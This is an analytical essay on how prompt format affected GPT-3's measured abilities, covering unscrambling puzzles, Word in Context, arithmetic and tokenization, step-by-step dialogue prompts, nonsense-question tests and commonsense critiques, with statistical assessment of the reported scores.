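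If examples only locate a task, a good enough description should be able to replace them, and scores should level off once the task is clear. If the model learns something from each example, scores should keep rising, and no short description will do as well. The word puzzles in OpenAI's paper look more like learning. Brown and colleagues distorted 10,000 common words in several ways and asked the full GPT-3 to restore them. Besides the inserted punctuation and the reversed words, they used three kinds of rearrangement, with these percentages correct:

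| Puzzle | No examples | 1 example | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters rotated ("lyinevitab" for "inevitably") | 3.7 | 21.7 | 37.9 |
| Letters scrambled except the first and last | 2.3 | 8.6 | 15.1 |
| Letters scrambled except the first two and last two | 8.9 | 25.9 | 39.7 |

One example is enough to show that the answer should be an ordinary English word, but accuracy kept rising well beyond that. The instruction to unscramble the letters was accurate for these puzzles, so the examples weren't just making up for a misleading prompt, as they may have been with the inserted punctuation. GPT-3 is also unlikely to have memorised the answers. When the researchers checked the items that overlapped with the training text, they mostly found trivial cases such as "kayak = kayak".

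This evidence has the same gap that Reynolds and McDonell found in the translation scores. The one instruction that OpenAI's paper prints for the puzzles doesn't mention that the letters have been rotated or that the first two are already in place. A solver who notices these patterns in the examples has a much easier job. A better instruction might have supplied the same information without any examples, and Branwen's success with spaces between the letters shows that the format could be improved. Even if so, a model given the examples would still be taking a rule from them and applying it to new words. "Locating a task" doesn't describe this well unless the model had already learned that very puzzle in training.

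Invented words are a simpler case. Brown and colleagues defined a "Gigamuru" as a Japanese musical instrument, and GPT-3 wrote a sentence in which the narrator got one from an uncle and loves to play it at home. The model can't have learned the word's meaning in training. Nostalgebraist found this more remarkable than most of the paper's results and thought it odd that the researchers had tried only a handful of words and computed no score.

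### Later experiments on the two explanations

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, designed experiments to measure the two processes separately. They called one task recognition, which is close to task location, and the other task learning, which means picking up a link between inputs and labels that the model hadn't met in training. Suppose a prompt lists film reviews with the labels "positive" and "negative" assigned at random. If the model still labels the next review correctly, it must be using what it knew before, since the examples contain no reliable answers. If the labels are instead meaningless symbols, the model can get them right only by working out from the examples which symbol goes with which kind of review.

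Pan and colleagues tested three families of models, including GPT-3, on many classification datasets. Task recognition alone gave non-trivial results, but it did not improve with larger models or more examples. Task learning appeared as models grew, and it kept improving as examples were added to the prompt. Each explanation therefore accounts for part of what examples do.

This division fits the older results quite well. GPT-3 had learned to translate French to English in training, and on Curie ten examples added almost nothing to a clear prompt. Restoring words with inserted punctuation is an artificial task, and both model size and examples mattered there. With a hundred examples, the model with 1.3 billion weights got 4 percent right, the 13-billion model 27 percent and the full GPT-3 67 percent. Classification differs from both tasks, though, so the comparison is an argument by analogy.

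*Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, a paper from September 2025, attributes recognition and learning to different attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. One experiment used prompts that combine two tasks. For example, a prompt gives "Germany, quick" and the first answer, "Berlin", and the model has to supply the second. The researchers disabled the 3 percent of heads most involved in recognising or learning one of the tasks and measured the effect on the other. They concluded that each task relies on its own set of learning heads, which build on heads that track the combined task as a whole. If so, recognition and learning are separate processes, and a model can use both on a single prompt.

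The premise that a prompt can't teach a language needs some qualification. In *Explicit Learning and the LLM in Machine Translation*, Marmonier, Bawden and Sagot (2025) made artificial languages by applying cryptographic transformations to French or Latin, and gave models a grammar book for them. Contrary to what earlier studies had found, the models showed a measurable ability to use the book's explanations when translating to and from English. A grammar book contains far more than a list of sentence pairs, and a disguised form of French may let a model reuse some of the French it knows. The result shows that translation doesn't always depend on finding a skill the model already has, but it doesn't weaken the case that GPT-3's French came from training.

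### Examples in prompts for recent models

In 2020, adding examples was the standard way to improve a base model's score. On recent models, the benefit depends heavily on the task. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) tested examples with written-out reasoning on two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K (school-level word problems) and MATH (competition problems). A conventional prompt with eight such examples generally did no better than a prompt with none. The researchers then tried examples with solutions written by two strong models, Qwen-max and DeepSeek-R1. These usually beat the conventional eight, and Qwen2.5-72B scored higher on MATH with six examples from Qwen-max than with none. In most other cases, the improvement over no examples was small or absent.

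*Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* attributes this to the models already reasoning well enough that examples add little. Qwen2.5 dates from 2024, so newer models probably need worked examples in school mathematics even less. The finding resembles the one from Curie, where examples helped little once the prompt made the task clear.

This result doesn't carry over to tasks where the user wants a particular convention or standard. In the 2026 experiment on rating politeness and offensiveness, prompts with examples did at least as well as the alternatives with nearly every model. People disagree about where offensiveness begins, and a model can't infer from the word "offensive" where a given group of raters would draw the line, but it can from a few rated texts. Anthropic's warning about examples of tool use concerns the opposite situation, in which the model already has several good approaches.

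## Word meanings and arithmetic: tasks the paper reported as weak

In OpenAI's paper, GPT-3 did no better than guessing at judging whether a word meant the same thing in two sentences, and it got most four-digit sums wrong. A reader could reasonably conclude that it lacked both abilities, whereas even its worst translation scores showed that it knew some French. Users changed the format of both tasks and reported large improvements, though they measured some of these much better than others.

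### Word in Context

Word in Context (WiC), a dataset in SuperGLUE, tests whether a word has the same sense in two sentences. One item pairs "Room and board" with a sentence about nailing boards across windows, so the right answer is no. Half of the answers are yes, so a model that always gave the same answer would score 50 percent. People score about 80 percent.

With 32 solved examples in the prompt, GPT-3 scored 49.4 percent on the test set. BERT-Large, an older and far smaller model fine-tuned for the task, scored just under 70 percent. Brown and colleagues wrote that none of the several phrasings they tried worked well. They suspected that GPT-3 was weak at comparing two pieces of text more generally, because it also did poorly at judging whether one sentence implies another.

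The appendix also gives scores for WiC's development set, which vary more. The full GPT-3 scored 55.3 percent with 32 examples, 48.6 percent with one, and zero with none. Guessing on a yes-or-no task would not produce a score of zero, so GPT-3 was evidently not giving either answer in a form that the scoring accepted, much as it had sometimes failed to attempt a translation.

### Writing down each meaning before comparing them

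Matt Brockman, an early API user, had GPT-3 first write down what the word meant in each sentence and then judge whether the meanings matched.

A run of this kind on Davinci, dated 1 August 2020 and probably Brockman's own, used three prompts for each item. The first prompt presented the first sentence as something a man named Tom had said, then had GPT-3 fill in a synonym that Tom gave when asked about the word. The second prompt did the same with the second sentence. It still contained the first sentence and its synonym, so GPT-3 was likely to repeat the synonym if the word had the same sense in both. The third prompt left out the sentences, attributed one synonym to Tom and the other to a man named Jerry, and had GPT-3 say whether the two men were basically saying the same thing.

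GPT-3 gave "perform" as a synonym for "play" in a sentence about a speech that hadn't played well with the public, and "compete" in "Play football". It then correctly answered that the word had different meanings in the two sentences. Comparing synonyms fails when one synonym covers both senses. GPT-3 gave "conclusion" for "end" both in a sentence about an experiment's inglorious end and in "The end was exciting", so it answered that the meanings were the same, but in WiC they are different senses.

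GPT-3 generated the definitions in the solved examples, which covered ten nouns and ten verbs from the training set. All of these definitions stayed in the prompts, including a claim that to "play" the casinos means to cheat or swindle.

The score in this run was 69.3 percent, with 442 of the 638 development items correct. Branwen wrote that better prompting could raise the WiC score above 70 percent. This run scored 71.6 percent on nouns and 65.4 percent on verbs.

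Brockman (2023), in *So It Turns Out that Davinci Has Always Been Able to Do Word in Context*, tested a simpler version on the original Davinci and its successors. A single prompt now covered the whole item. Each of its ten solved examples had this layout, shown here with invented sentences:

```
Contexts: 'We fished from the bank.'; 'The bank raised its fees.'
Term: 'bank'
Meaning: In the first sentence, 'bank' means the side of a river.
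In the second, 'bank' means a company that lends money.
They are dissimilar
```

For a new item, the prompt ended after "Meaning:". Brockman also wrote the same content as JSON, a standard format for structured data, and as pretend program code in which a function compares two senses. The code version was the only one Brockman also ran without examples.

### How far the scores are from chance

A model that guesses on n items has an expected score of 50 percent with a standard error of √(0.25/n). The standard error is 2.0 percentage points for the 638 development items and 1.3 for the 1,400 test items. The last column divides each score's distance from 50 by the standard error.

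| Prompt for the original Davinci | Items | Score (%) | Standard errors from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's format, 32 examples | 1,400 (test) | 49.4 | −0.4 |
| OpenAI's format, 32 examples | 638 | 55.3 | +2.7 |
| Synonyms in three prompts, 2020 | 638 | 69.3 | +9.7 |
| Meanings in plain text, 10 examples, 2023 | 638 | 60 | +5.1 |
| Meanings in JSON, 10 examples, 2023 | 638 | 57 | +3.5 |
| Meanings in code, 10 examples, 2023 | 638 | 55 | +2.5 |
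| Meanings in code, no examples, 2023 | 638 | 47 | −1.5 |

Guessing would produce a score as far from 50 percent as the plain-text format's 60 percent about once in a million tries, so GPT-3 was clearly not guessing. The code format's 55 percent is weaker evidence, because guessing would produce a gap that large about once in 90 tries, and Brockman had tried three formats. Without examples, Davinci scored about what one would expect from guessing. This doesn't show that Davinci needed examples, because the prompt was written as code, and Davinci did worst with code even when it had examples.

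Beating OpenAI's prompt is harder than beating chance. Brockman's 60 percent isn't directly comparable to the paper's 49.4 percent because the two scores come from different sets of items. On the development set, OpenAI's format had scored 55.3 percent. Brockman's lead of 4.7 points over that score is about 1.7 standard errors if the two runs are treated as independent, which is suggestive at best. The 2020 run's lead of 14 points over OpenAI's format is about five standard errors, far too large to be luck.

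OpenAI's score fell from 55.3 on the development set to 49.4 on the test set, and the users' scores might fall too. Researchers had tried several phrasings before settling on one, and a phrasing that happens to suit one set of items may lose its advantage on another. The user behind the 2020 run had apparently scored 67.2 percent on the same development items with an earlier version, then changed it. Revisions like this could account for a few points, though hardly for 19. Nobody seems to have run the method on the test set, whose answers are not public.

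Contamination is harder to rule out. Brockman warned that the development set might have entered the training data of the newer models, which did better. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 scored between 67 and 69 percent with ten examples, and OthersideAI's *Re-Running Word in Context* (2023), which extended the tests to other models, reports 74 to 75 percent for GPT-4. The original Davinci had the same weights whichever prompt it received, so memorised answers alone wouldn't explain why one prompt scored so much higher. But WiC's makers took its sentences from dictionaries and similar resources, including Wiktionary, which list example sentences under the sense they illustrate. If those entries were in GPT-3's training data, a prompt that asked for a word's meaning could have led the model to reproduce the definition listed with that sentence.

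It is also uncertain how much of the gain came from writing down the meanings. Brockman never gave the original Davinci his ten examples without the meanings. For text-davinci-003, he removed this step from the prompt without examples, and accuracy fell from 61 to 59 percent, a difference that chance could easily produce. On text-davinci-002, it fell from 55 to 50 percent. That model also scored 39 percent with the plain-text examples, more than five standard errors below chance, and 63 percent with the same examples in JSON. OthersideAI called the low score weird but did not explain it. Ordinary guessing can't account for it, so something in the format or in how the answers were read must have gone systematically wrong.

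### Sums and the way GPT-3 splits numbers

OpenAI tested arithmetic with questions such as "What is 48 plus 76?" and 2,000 random problems for each type. These are the full GPT-3's scores, in percent:

| Task | No examples | 1 example | 50 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-digit addition | 76.9 | 99.6 | 100.0 |
| 3-digit addition | 34.2 | 65.5 | 80.4 |
| 4-digit addition | 4.0 | 14.0 | 25.5 |
| 5-digit addition | 0.7 | 3.5 | 9.3 |
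| 2-digit subtraction | 58.0 | 86.4 | 98.9 |
| 3-digit subtraction | 48.3 | 78.7 | 94.2 |
| 4-digit subtraction | 7.5 | 14.0 | 26.8 |
| 5-digit subtraction | 0.8 | 3.8 | 9.9 |
| 2-digit multiplication | 19.8 | 27.4 | 29.2 |
| Three single digits, such as 6+(4*8) | 9.8 | 14.3 | 21.3 |

Brown and colleagues searched the training data for the 2,000 three-digit addition problems in their test and found only 17, so GPT-3 had not simply memorised the sums. Its wrong answers often came from failing to carry a one, which is a mistake in calculating. But its accuracy fell sharply on five-digit problems, where a method that works for three digits should still work.

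One possible reason for GPT-3's weak arithmetic is that it doesn't receive numbers as individual digits. In *bpe blues +*, nostalgebraist worked out how GPT-2's tokenizer, which GPT-3 seemed to share, splits every number up to 9999. Numbers of one or two digits are single tokens. Of the three-digit numbers, 45 percent are one token and 55 percent are two, with no evident rule. Nearly all four-digit numbers are two tokens, but they are split in different places. For example, 3500 becomes 35 and 00, while 4500 becomes 4 and 500.

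Adding on paper depends on lining up units with units and tens with tens. In 485 + 495, the tokenizer splits the first number into 48 and 5 and the second into 4 and 95, so the tens digit is at the end of one number's first token and at the start of the other's second token. GPT-3 would have to learn from examples what each token is worth in each position, because nothing in the tokens shows that 48 contains a 4 and an 8. Nostalgebraist thought this made arithmetic look harder for GPT-3 than people assumed. He also pointed out that words have the same problem and GPT-3 handles words very well, so tokenization wasn't a complete explanation.

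### Thousands commas and other formats

Writing 4500 as 4,500 forces the tokenizer to split the number at the comma. Every group then has at most three digits, and the groups in two numbers line up because people place commas by counting from the right. According to Branwen, Brockman tested thousands of problems of different sizes and found that commas improved GPT-3's accuracy several-fold and dollar signs improved it further, but Branwen gives no scores. Based on OpenAI's results with 50 examples, accuracy could rise at most fourfold on four-digit addition and by a quarter on three-digit addition, so a several-fold improvement is possible only on the harder problems. Branwen saw the same effect in his own dialogue with GPT-3, which failed badly at a sum without commas and often got it exactly right with them.

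Branwen suggests that commas give numbers a consistent encoding. This is only partly true for GPT-3, which still splits many three-digit groups in two, but commas do make the units it has to align shorter and more regular.

The best measurements come from later models, whose tokenizer has a simpler rule: it cuts a long number into groups of three digits, starting from the left. Singh and Strouse (2024) compared this with the grouping that commas produce. Their illustration is 8302080 + 3529456 = 11831536. Without commas, the tokens are

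830|208|0 + 352|945|6 = 118|315|36.

The answer has one digit more than the numbers above it, so its groups no longer correspond to theirs. With commas, the sum becomes

8|302|080 + 3|529|456 = 11|831|536,

and each group of the answer is the sum of the two groups in the same position. Commas raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.6 to 97.8 percent and GPT-4's from 84.4 to 98.9. The models' weights and the problems were the same, so this is strong evidence that grouping can hide an ability to add. It doesn't tell us how large the effect was for GPT-3, with its less regular tokens.

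Another experiment seems to contradict this. Akyürek and Akyürek (2022), in *Notes on Teaching GPT-3 Adding Numbers*, gave three solved sums to code-davinci-002, a later relative of GPT-3 trained on code, and tested it on 100 pairs of numbers at each length. When they inserted commas or spaces as delimiters, the model failed at sums it could do in the ordinary format.

Akyürek and Akyürek apparently put delimiters between single digits, so that 134 became 1,3,4. This gives the model one token per digit, which should be ideal for adding column by column. But hardly anyone writes sums that way, and digits separated by commas look more like a list than a number. They suggest that the method the model had learned for addition was probably not digit by digit, because its tokenizer does not split numbers into single digits. Thousands commas both align the groups of digits and are common in print.

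If this is right, a good number format must suit what the model has read as well as how it splits text. Other reports fit this. Akyürek and Akyürek got worse results on seven-digit sums when they wrote "+" instead of "plus". Branwen reports that an API user posting as DutytoDevelop found that GPT-3 seemed to do better when numbers were spelled out in words. A model can also learn an unusual format through training. In 2021, Nogueira and colleagues trained T5, a much smaller model, on sums in several notations. Ordinary decimal digits worked worst, and a notation that labelled each digit with its power of ten allowed accurate addition of numbers up to 60 digits long.

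### Sums worked out in a character's dialogue

Multiplication requires several intermediate results. To multiply 37 by 24, most people would work out 37 × 20 = 740 and 37 × 4 = 148, then add them to get 888. In July 2020, AI Dungeon players and API users found that GPT-3 could often solve problems like this if a fictional character talked through them. A player would set up a scene, ask the character for the answer and have it explain each step. In one such dialogue, mentioned by Branwen, the user had Holo, a wolf-girl from an anime series, guess an answer and check it.

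The fiction made a base model more likely to write out its working. On most pages that contain a sum, the answer comes straight after the equals sign, so the most probable continuation of a bare sum is an answer. A patient character explaining something to a friend will probably go through the steps.

Writing out the steps also changes what GPT-3 can compute. GPT-3 passes its input through a fixed number of layers for each token, so if the answer comes first, all the work has to fit into those layers. If GPT-3 first writes "37 × 4 = 148", it can read 148 from the text when it does the addition.

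Each extra step also adds a chance of error. In *NN Inner Monologue*, Branwen models the chance of a correct result as Pⁿ, where each of n steps succeeds with probability P and one mistake ruins the answer. With five steps, that chance is 59 percent when P is 90 percent and 95 percent when P is 99 percent. Splitting a problem therefore helps if the smaller steps are much more reliable than the whole. One mistake is enough to produce the completion that gave Reynolds and McDonell 27 instead of 81 for f(f(3)), since correctly squaring 3 to get 9 and then multiplying 9 by 3 instead of by itself gives 27.

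A user named Robertson recorded in unusual detail how much a person contributed to one of these successes. He wanted GPT-3 to add up a list of numbers by recursion, which means adding the first number to the total of the rest. He first asked AI Dungeon how to do this and hinted that the answer had two steps. GPT-3 explained the first step wrongly but recovered after further questions.

To do the calculation, Robertson ran two games in separate browser tabs. One reliably returned the first number in the list, and the other kept the running total. The second game made mistakes at first. It managed simple additions but struggled with large ones, and in one attempt it almost learned to carry. A full run succeeded after Robertson twice asked for a new completion because GPT-3 hadn't given an answer.

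GPT-3 picked out first items and added small numbers, while Robertson divided up the work, passed results between the tabs and noticed when a reply wasn't an answer. This supports a smaller claim than his conclusion that several instances of GPT-3 could together carry out recursive functions. He was open about his own role and called the result a toy example. One reader commented that the demonstrations people shared most would tend to be those in which the human's work was hardest to see.

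Another reader pasted Robertson's question into a new AI Dungeon game and got a useless reply that recommended a function called "recursive_sum()". The reply may not have come from GPT-3, since AI Dungeon used GPT-2 for the first passage after an opening the player wrote.

The players did not score their dialogues on a fixed set of arithmetic problems, and retries alone could produce impressive examples. OpenAI had measured GPT-3's accuracy on two-digit multiplication at 29.2 percent. If each attempt independently had that chance of success, a player who knew the answer and made up to five attempts, stopping at the first correct one, would succeed 82 percent of the time without any dialogue.

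Two years later, Akyürek and Akyürek compared addition with and without written steps, again on code-davinci-002. The steps did not clearly help with numbers in the ordinary format. When commas separated the digits, the model failed without steps and did much better with them, though still worse than on ordinary sums without steps. Accuracy fell when the researchers removed the written digits and carries from the solved examples. It made little or no difference whether the prompt began by calling the model "a perfect calculator" or a robot. This suggests that the personas used in 2020 helped mainly because they led GPT-3 to write down intermediate results. Two prompts that asked for step-by-step thinking without giving a worked example did not help with these sums.

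API users soon added written reasons to other tasks. *How We Accidentally Gave our Bots Their Personalities* describes the simplest layout, with a line labelled "reason" between the input and output of each solved example. *How to dramatically improve the reasoning ability of GPT-3* shows the effect of adding reasons on Davinci's log probabilities, using the question of whether a set of legal compliance tools would be a good product to sell to startups. Without reasons in the examples, Davinci gave "Yes" a probability of 53 percent and "No" 42. With reasons, it wrote that startups are small and have no legal department, and the probability of "No" rose to 88 percent.

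The change is large, but one of the new reasons in the prompt was that startups are usually too small for an in-house legal team, so GPT-3 may have needed only to repeat it. The post's other example, on whether some dogs are smaller than cats, has no such hint, and the answer still changed from wrong to right. Two examples are too few to show how often this happens.

Academic papers on "scratchpads" and "chain-of-thought" prompting followed in 2021 and 2022, and companies later trained models to write out their reasoning. In an April 2026 article for *The Atlantic*, "How 4chan Gamers Accidentally Invented AI 'Reasoning'", Alex Reisner traced the idea to the players, some of whom posted on the anonymous message board 4chan. He argues that the AI industry is just copying their trick.

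The dates support the players' claim to have been first with the prompting method, but they don't show that anyone copied it. In *NN Inner Monologue*, Branwen, who also credits the players, describes the later versions as rediscoveries by EleutherAI and then by several academic groups. Ling and colleagues had already published work in 2017 on models trained to explain their solutions to mathematics problems, whereas the players got the steps from a model not trained for the purpose, using only the prompt.

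## Nonsense and common-sense questions: what a failed prompt shows

GPT-3's scores on word meanings improved when users changed the prompt, so at least some of its failures didn't show the limits of its ability. In the summer of 2020, users and critics argued over how many failures could be explained this way. When GPT-3 gave absurd answers to questions a child could answer, experienced prompt writers replied that the questioner had used the wrong prompt.

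### Lacker's question-and-answer test

In July 2020 Kevin Lacker, a software engineer with beta access, published *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test*, a series of interviews testing how close the model came to passing for a person. Every session began with OpenAI's suggested question-and-answer prompt. It contained five questions about American facts, such as life expectancy, past presidents and the winner of the 1995 World Series, each answered in a complete sentence. Lacker used the default prompt so that nobody could accuse him of picking one to prove a point.

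GPT-3 did well on trivia. It named Thomas Jefferson as president in 1801 and Toledo as the city in the northwest corner of Ohio, and Lacker judged it better than people at such questions. It also got most of the everyday questions right, though it answered that a pencil is heavier than a toaster.

GPT-3 did much worse when a question had no sensible answer. It wrote that the sun has one eye and that it takes two rainbows to jump from Hawaii to seventeen. When Lacker asked how to "sporgle a morgle", it answered that you use a sporgle. It named Queen Elizabeth I as president of the United States in 1600 and predicted that the New York Yankees would win the World Series in each of the next three years. Lacker concluded that GPT-3 wasn't quite able to say that a question was nonsense or that it didn't know the answer.

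The prompt makes this conclusion doubtful. All five examples pair a reasonable question with a direct answer, so a refusal would be an unlikely continuation whatever the model had learned about the sun. Earlier answers also stayed in the prompt during a session, so once GPT-3 had written that Lacker's foot had two eyes, giving the sun an eye fitted the pattern. Lacker acknowledged part of the problem, warning that other prompts could change the model's behaviour drastically and that his contained no examples of nonsense.

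The examples may also have helped GPT-3 with ordinary questions. For *All your questions answered* (2020), the blogger Janelle Shane asked it single questions about a horse ten times each, without examples. Nine of the ten answers about the number of legs were right, although seven of those were odd, such as "4. The other leg is attached to the ground." Only one answer about the number of eyes was right. With Lacker's prompt, GPT-3 gave the correct number of eyes for a giraffe and a spider. Anyone who asked Shane's question about eyes only once would probably have concluded that GPT-3 lacked this knowledge.

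### Prompts that let GPT-3 reject a question

Nick Cammarata of OpenAI replied to Lacker on Twitter that GPT-3 wasn't trying to be right. It was completing a text about an AI, so the text had to establish what that AI could do. Cammarata added an introduction describing a conversation with a "brilliant AI" that answers normal questions. It continued:

```
If the question is "nonsense" the AI says "yo be real"
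```

He also added two examples of nonsense questions with this reply, and GPT-3 then began to reject such questions. Branwen called prompts of this kind "uncertainty prompts". Cammarata said he hadn't tried many versions and might have been lucky, so Arram Sabeti tested the idea further in another part of *GPT-3*.

Sabeti set the temperature to zero and displayed the probabilities of the possible next tokens. For "How many bonks are in a quoit?", the first token of "yo be real" had a probability of 35.9 percent, and the next most probable token, "A", had 17.5 percent. When he typed "A" himself, GPT-3 continued with the claim that a quoit has two bonks. The new prompt had made the rejection more probable, but GPT-3 could still produce the invented answer.

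The result also depended heavily on the temperature. At zero, GPT-3 rejects the question every time. At a temperature of 1, by these numbers, it would begin with "yo" in only about 36 percent of runs. Many of the other replies would probably be attempts at an answer, since an answer can begin in many ways. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) argue in *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* that log probabilities express uncertainty about tokens, which are ways of wording a claim, rather than about whether the claim is true. A fixed phrase for rejecting questions partly avoids this problem, because hardly any other reply would begin with "yo".

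Sabeti then wrote a longer prompt with 13 solved examples, five of them nonsense, and tried it on new questions. He reported these totals:

| Type of question | Correctly accepted or rejected |
|---|---|
| Common factual questions | 10 of 10 |
| Less common or more complicated questions | 8 of 10 |
| Questions about physically impossible things | 6 of 6 |
| Sensible questions with no knowable answer | 5 of 10 |
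| Nonsense questions | 14 of 15 |

The table counts whether GPT-3 treated each question as sensible, so a wrong answer still counts as a success. Four of the six answers about impossible things were wrong, including the claim that a person can walk to Mars. The unknowable questions included what Cleopatra had for breakfast on the day she met Julius Caesar. Answering "yo be real" to that is defensible, but the phrase then covered questions with unknown answers as well as nonsense.

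The first common factual question that GPT-3 got wrong was "How does a computer hard drive work?", which it rejected. When Sabeti typed "A", it continued by explaining that the drive stores data with a magnetic field. He noticed that both examples in the prompt beginning with "How" were nonsense, so he added two sensible ones, about changing a tyre and how a radio works. After that, "yo" was no longer among the ten most probable tokens. The score of 10 out of 10 in the table includes this question as answered after he changed the prompt.

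Sabeti also rewrote some of the nonsense examples as eight sensible questions with similar wording. GPT-3 rejected six of them, including "Why does Hawaii have so many rainbows?" and "Where do people learn to play piano?" These mistakes suggest that GPT-3 was partly treating words from the nonsense examples, such as "rainbows", as signs of nonsense. Sabeti's totals exclude these eight questions, along with five sensible questions, such as how many eyes a spider has, that resembled other nonsense questions. GPT-3 accepted all five. With both groups included, it recognised 36 of 49 sensible questions, or 73 percent, compared with 81 percent in Sabeti's totals.

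Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, suspected that prompts like this separated ordinary questions from unusual ones, whether or not the unusual ones made sense. Davis (2022) tested this with a prompt that also allowed the reply "I don't know". GPT-3 answered "yo be real" when asked whether there are as many muses as planets in the solar system, and "I don't know" when asked whether anyone in Minneapolis plays the clarinet. Davis judged it better than chance at telling the three kinds of question apart but "certainly not reliable".

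By then OpenAI had released newer models, so Davis's results may not apply to the one Lacker used, but they are consistent with the results of Sabeti's rewrites. The model Lacker used had some ability to tell strange questions from familiar ones, which didn't show with his prompt. This is a weaker ability than recognising nonsense.

### Marcus and Davis's 157 tests

Davis had already published a much larger set of failures with Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at the same university and a prominent critic of language models. *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* lists 157 tests from August 2020. OpenAI hadn't given Marcus and Davis access, so Douglas Summers-Stay, a colleague who had it, ran the tests. Most of the prompts were short stories that stopped where common sense should supply the next step.

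Summers-Stay ran nine prompts only at a temperature of zero. He ran the other 74 twice, once at zero and once with his preferred settings of a 0.7 temperature, a 0.9 top-p and a penalty for repeated tokens. Marcus and Davis counted 71 completions as successes, 70 as failures and 16 as flawed.

*GPT-3, Bloviator*, published in MIT Technology Review, argued that GPT-3's comprehension of the world was "often seriously off", so nobody could really trust its output, and that it learned only correlations between words. The article prints six failures. In the best known, the prompt describes someone with a bad cold who pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice, can't smell anything and drinks it. GPT-3 continued the story with "You are now dead."

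For two of the six prompts, GPT-3 had produced an acceptable completion at the other setting. One prompt was about getting a dining table through a doorway that was too narrow. In the completion at a temperature of zero, the door is sawed in half, but in the one with Summers-Stay's preferred settings, the table is taken apart. In the other prompt, someone stirs lemonade with a cigarette. The article prints a completion that digresses to the Cremation Association of North America, while in the completion at zero the cigarette butt gets stuck in the glass. Marcus and Davis marked both alternatives as successes in their full list, but the article doesn't mention them.

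The grape juice failure is more robust, since GPT-3 treated the drink as harmful at both settings. Still, the prompt reads like the start of a cautionary tale. The detail about the cold matters only if there is something to smell, and Branwen had warned that a model will build on such details. In one run, GPT-3 added a moral about making sure you know what you are drinking.

Marcus and Davis also tried bleach, suntan lotion and lubricant in place of the grape juice. At a temperature of zero, the drinker ended up in hospital in all three completions, and Marcus and Davis counted these as successes. But the story ended badly whichever liquid the prompt named, so these successes are weak evidence that GPT-3 could tell poisons from drinks. A set of prompts that differ in one word is more informative than any single failure, because it shows what the completion depends on.

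Branwen objected to how Marcus and Davis chose their questions. They had first tried the questions on AI Dungeon and dropped those it answered reasonably, without keeping a record. Branwen pointed out that GPT-3 itself solved half of the remaining questions when Summers-Stay gave them to it. Marcus and Davis counted 45 percent, or 55 percent with the flawed completions included. They had designed the questions to be hard and used some near-duplicates, and they themselves called the totals "essentially meaningless."

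Branwen took the result as a warning against using AI Dungeon to test GPT-3. There were good reasons for that warning, but this result adds little to them. If a model has a 50% chance of answering each question correctly, and someone asks it again only the questions it got wrong, it will get about half of them right the second time, even though the model hasn't changed.

The screening also makes it impossible to estimate how often GPT-3 would have failed on the original questions. Some of them may have passed the screening only because AI Dungeon had sent them to GPT-2, which failed. But the 70 failures came from GPT-3 itself, so the objection doesn't explain them.

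### Whether any prompt works

Branwen argued more broadly for discounting failures because "sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence." In his view, a critic who has tried one prompt has shown very little, since a different prompt might work. He compared this to an IQ test, which a child can easily fail on purpose but can hardly ace by accident. He wanted critics to try several approaches, check the sampling settings and examine where completions went wrong.

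Marcus and Davis had expected this reply. They printed a longer version of the grape juice prompt, which said that some mixtures were dangerous and others perfectly fine, then offered both as lettered options. GPT-3 correctly chose "safe". They argued that nobody can know in advance which wording will produce the right answer. This is a strong point about reliability, since a person who needs to know whether a drink is safe can't tell which prompt gave the right answer. Branwen's claim was about what the model had learned, so both points can be true. The failures don't establish Marcus and Davis's stronger claim that GPT-3 had learned only correlations between words.

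The successful prompt isn't good evidence of knowledge either. A guess between two options is right half the time, and the prompt itself raised the possibility that the mixture was safe. A better test would use the same wording for ten harmless mixtures and ten dangerous ones. Guessing would get at least 18 of the 20 right only about once in 5,000 tries. So sampling can show that a model has knowledge if a correct answer is unlikely by chance and the prompt doesn't reveal it. Lacker's question about the president in 1801 meets both conditions.

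The other half of Branwen's claim is true if "prove" means to establish beyond any doubt. But failures can still make an ability less likely. Suppose that someone starts out thinking it equally likely that GPT-3 has an ability or lacks it. If it has the ability, each reasonable prompt brings it out with probability s, and if it lacks the ability, every prompt fails. After n independent failures, the probability that it has the ability is

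P(ability | n failures) = (1 − s)ⁿ / (1 + (1 − s)ⁿ).

With s at 30 percent, one failure lowers the probability from 50 to 41 percent, and ten failures lower it to 3 percent. If only one reasonable prompt in a hundred would work, ten failures lower it only to 47 percent. The same number of failures is therefore much stronger evidence against an ability that many prompts would bring out than against one that few would.

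The failures also have to be independent. Ten runs of the same prompt share its faults, and ten slightly different wordings may share them too. OpenAI had tried several phrasings for Word in Context without success before users found a better format. Failures are more convincing if the prompts differ in layout, examples and whether the model writes out its reasoning.

No number of failed prompts can refute the claim that some prompt works. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, there are roughly 10⁴⁷ possible prompts of just ten tokens, so nobody can try them all. And if a prompt may contain the answer, the claim is trivially true. Both sides would need to agree on a limit. For example, a skilled user could have one day and 20 practice questions to develop a prompt, then have to use it unchanged on new questions. If the prompt failed, the model might still have the ability, but that much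 effort wasn't enough to bring it out.

### Parity as evidence of inability

Branwen's parity test, in which GPT-3 gave both answers about equal probability, comes much closer to showing that it couldn't do a task. The idea came from a question on the forum LessWrong, *How well can the GPT architecture solve the parity task*, where a user suggested giving GPT-3 solved examples. Branwen put spaces between the digits so that BPE wouldn't hide them, but GPT-3 usually just copied the previous line.

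The equal probabilities are much stronger evidence that GPT-3 could not do the task than a wrong answer would be. If it had had even a slight ability, the correct answer should have been somewhat more probable on average, regardless of which answer was sampled. Branwen had also dealt with the most obvious formatting problem. The prompt may still have been flawed, because the original question mistakenly assigned 1 to an even number of ones, while its examples used 1 for an odd number. A prompt that copied both would have contradicted itself, although enough examples should have made the intended rule clear.

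There is also a theoretical reason to expect trouble. Changing any single digit reverses the answer, so a model can't ignore even one. GPT-3 is a transformer, a type of neural network, and *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* (Chiang and Cholak, 2022) discusses Hahn's proof that a transformer's decisions on tasks like this become less confident as the strings get longer. Its error approaches one bit per string, the same as if it gave each answer a probability of 50 percent.

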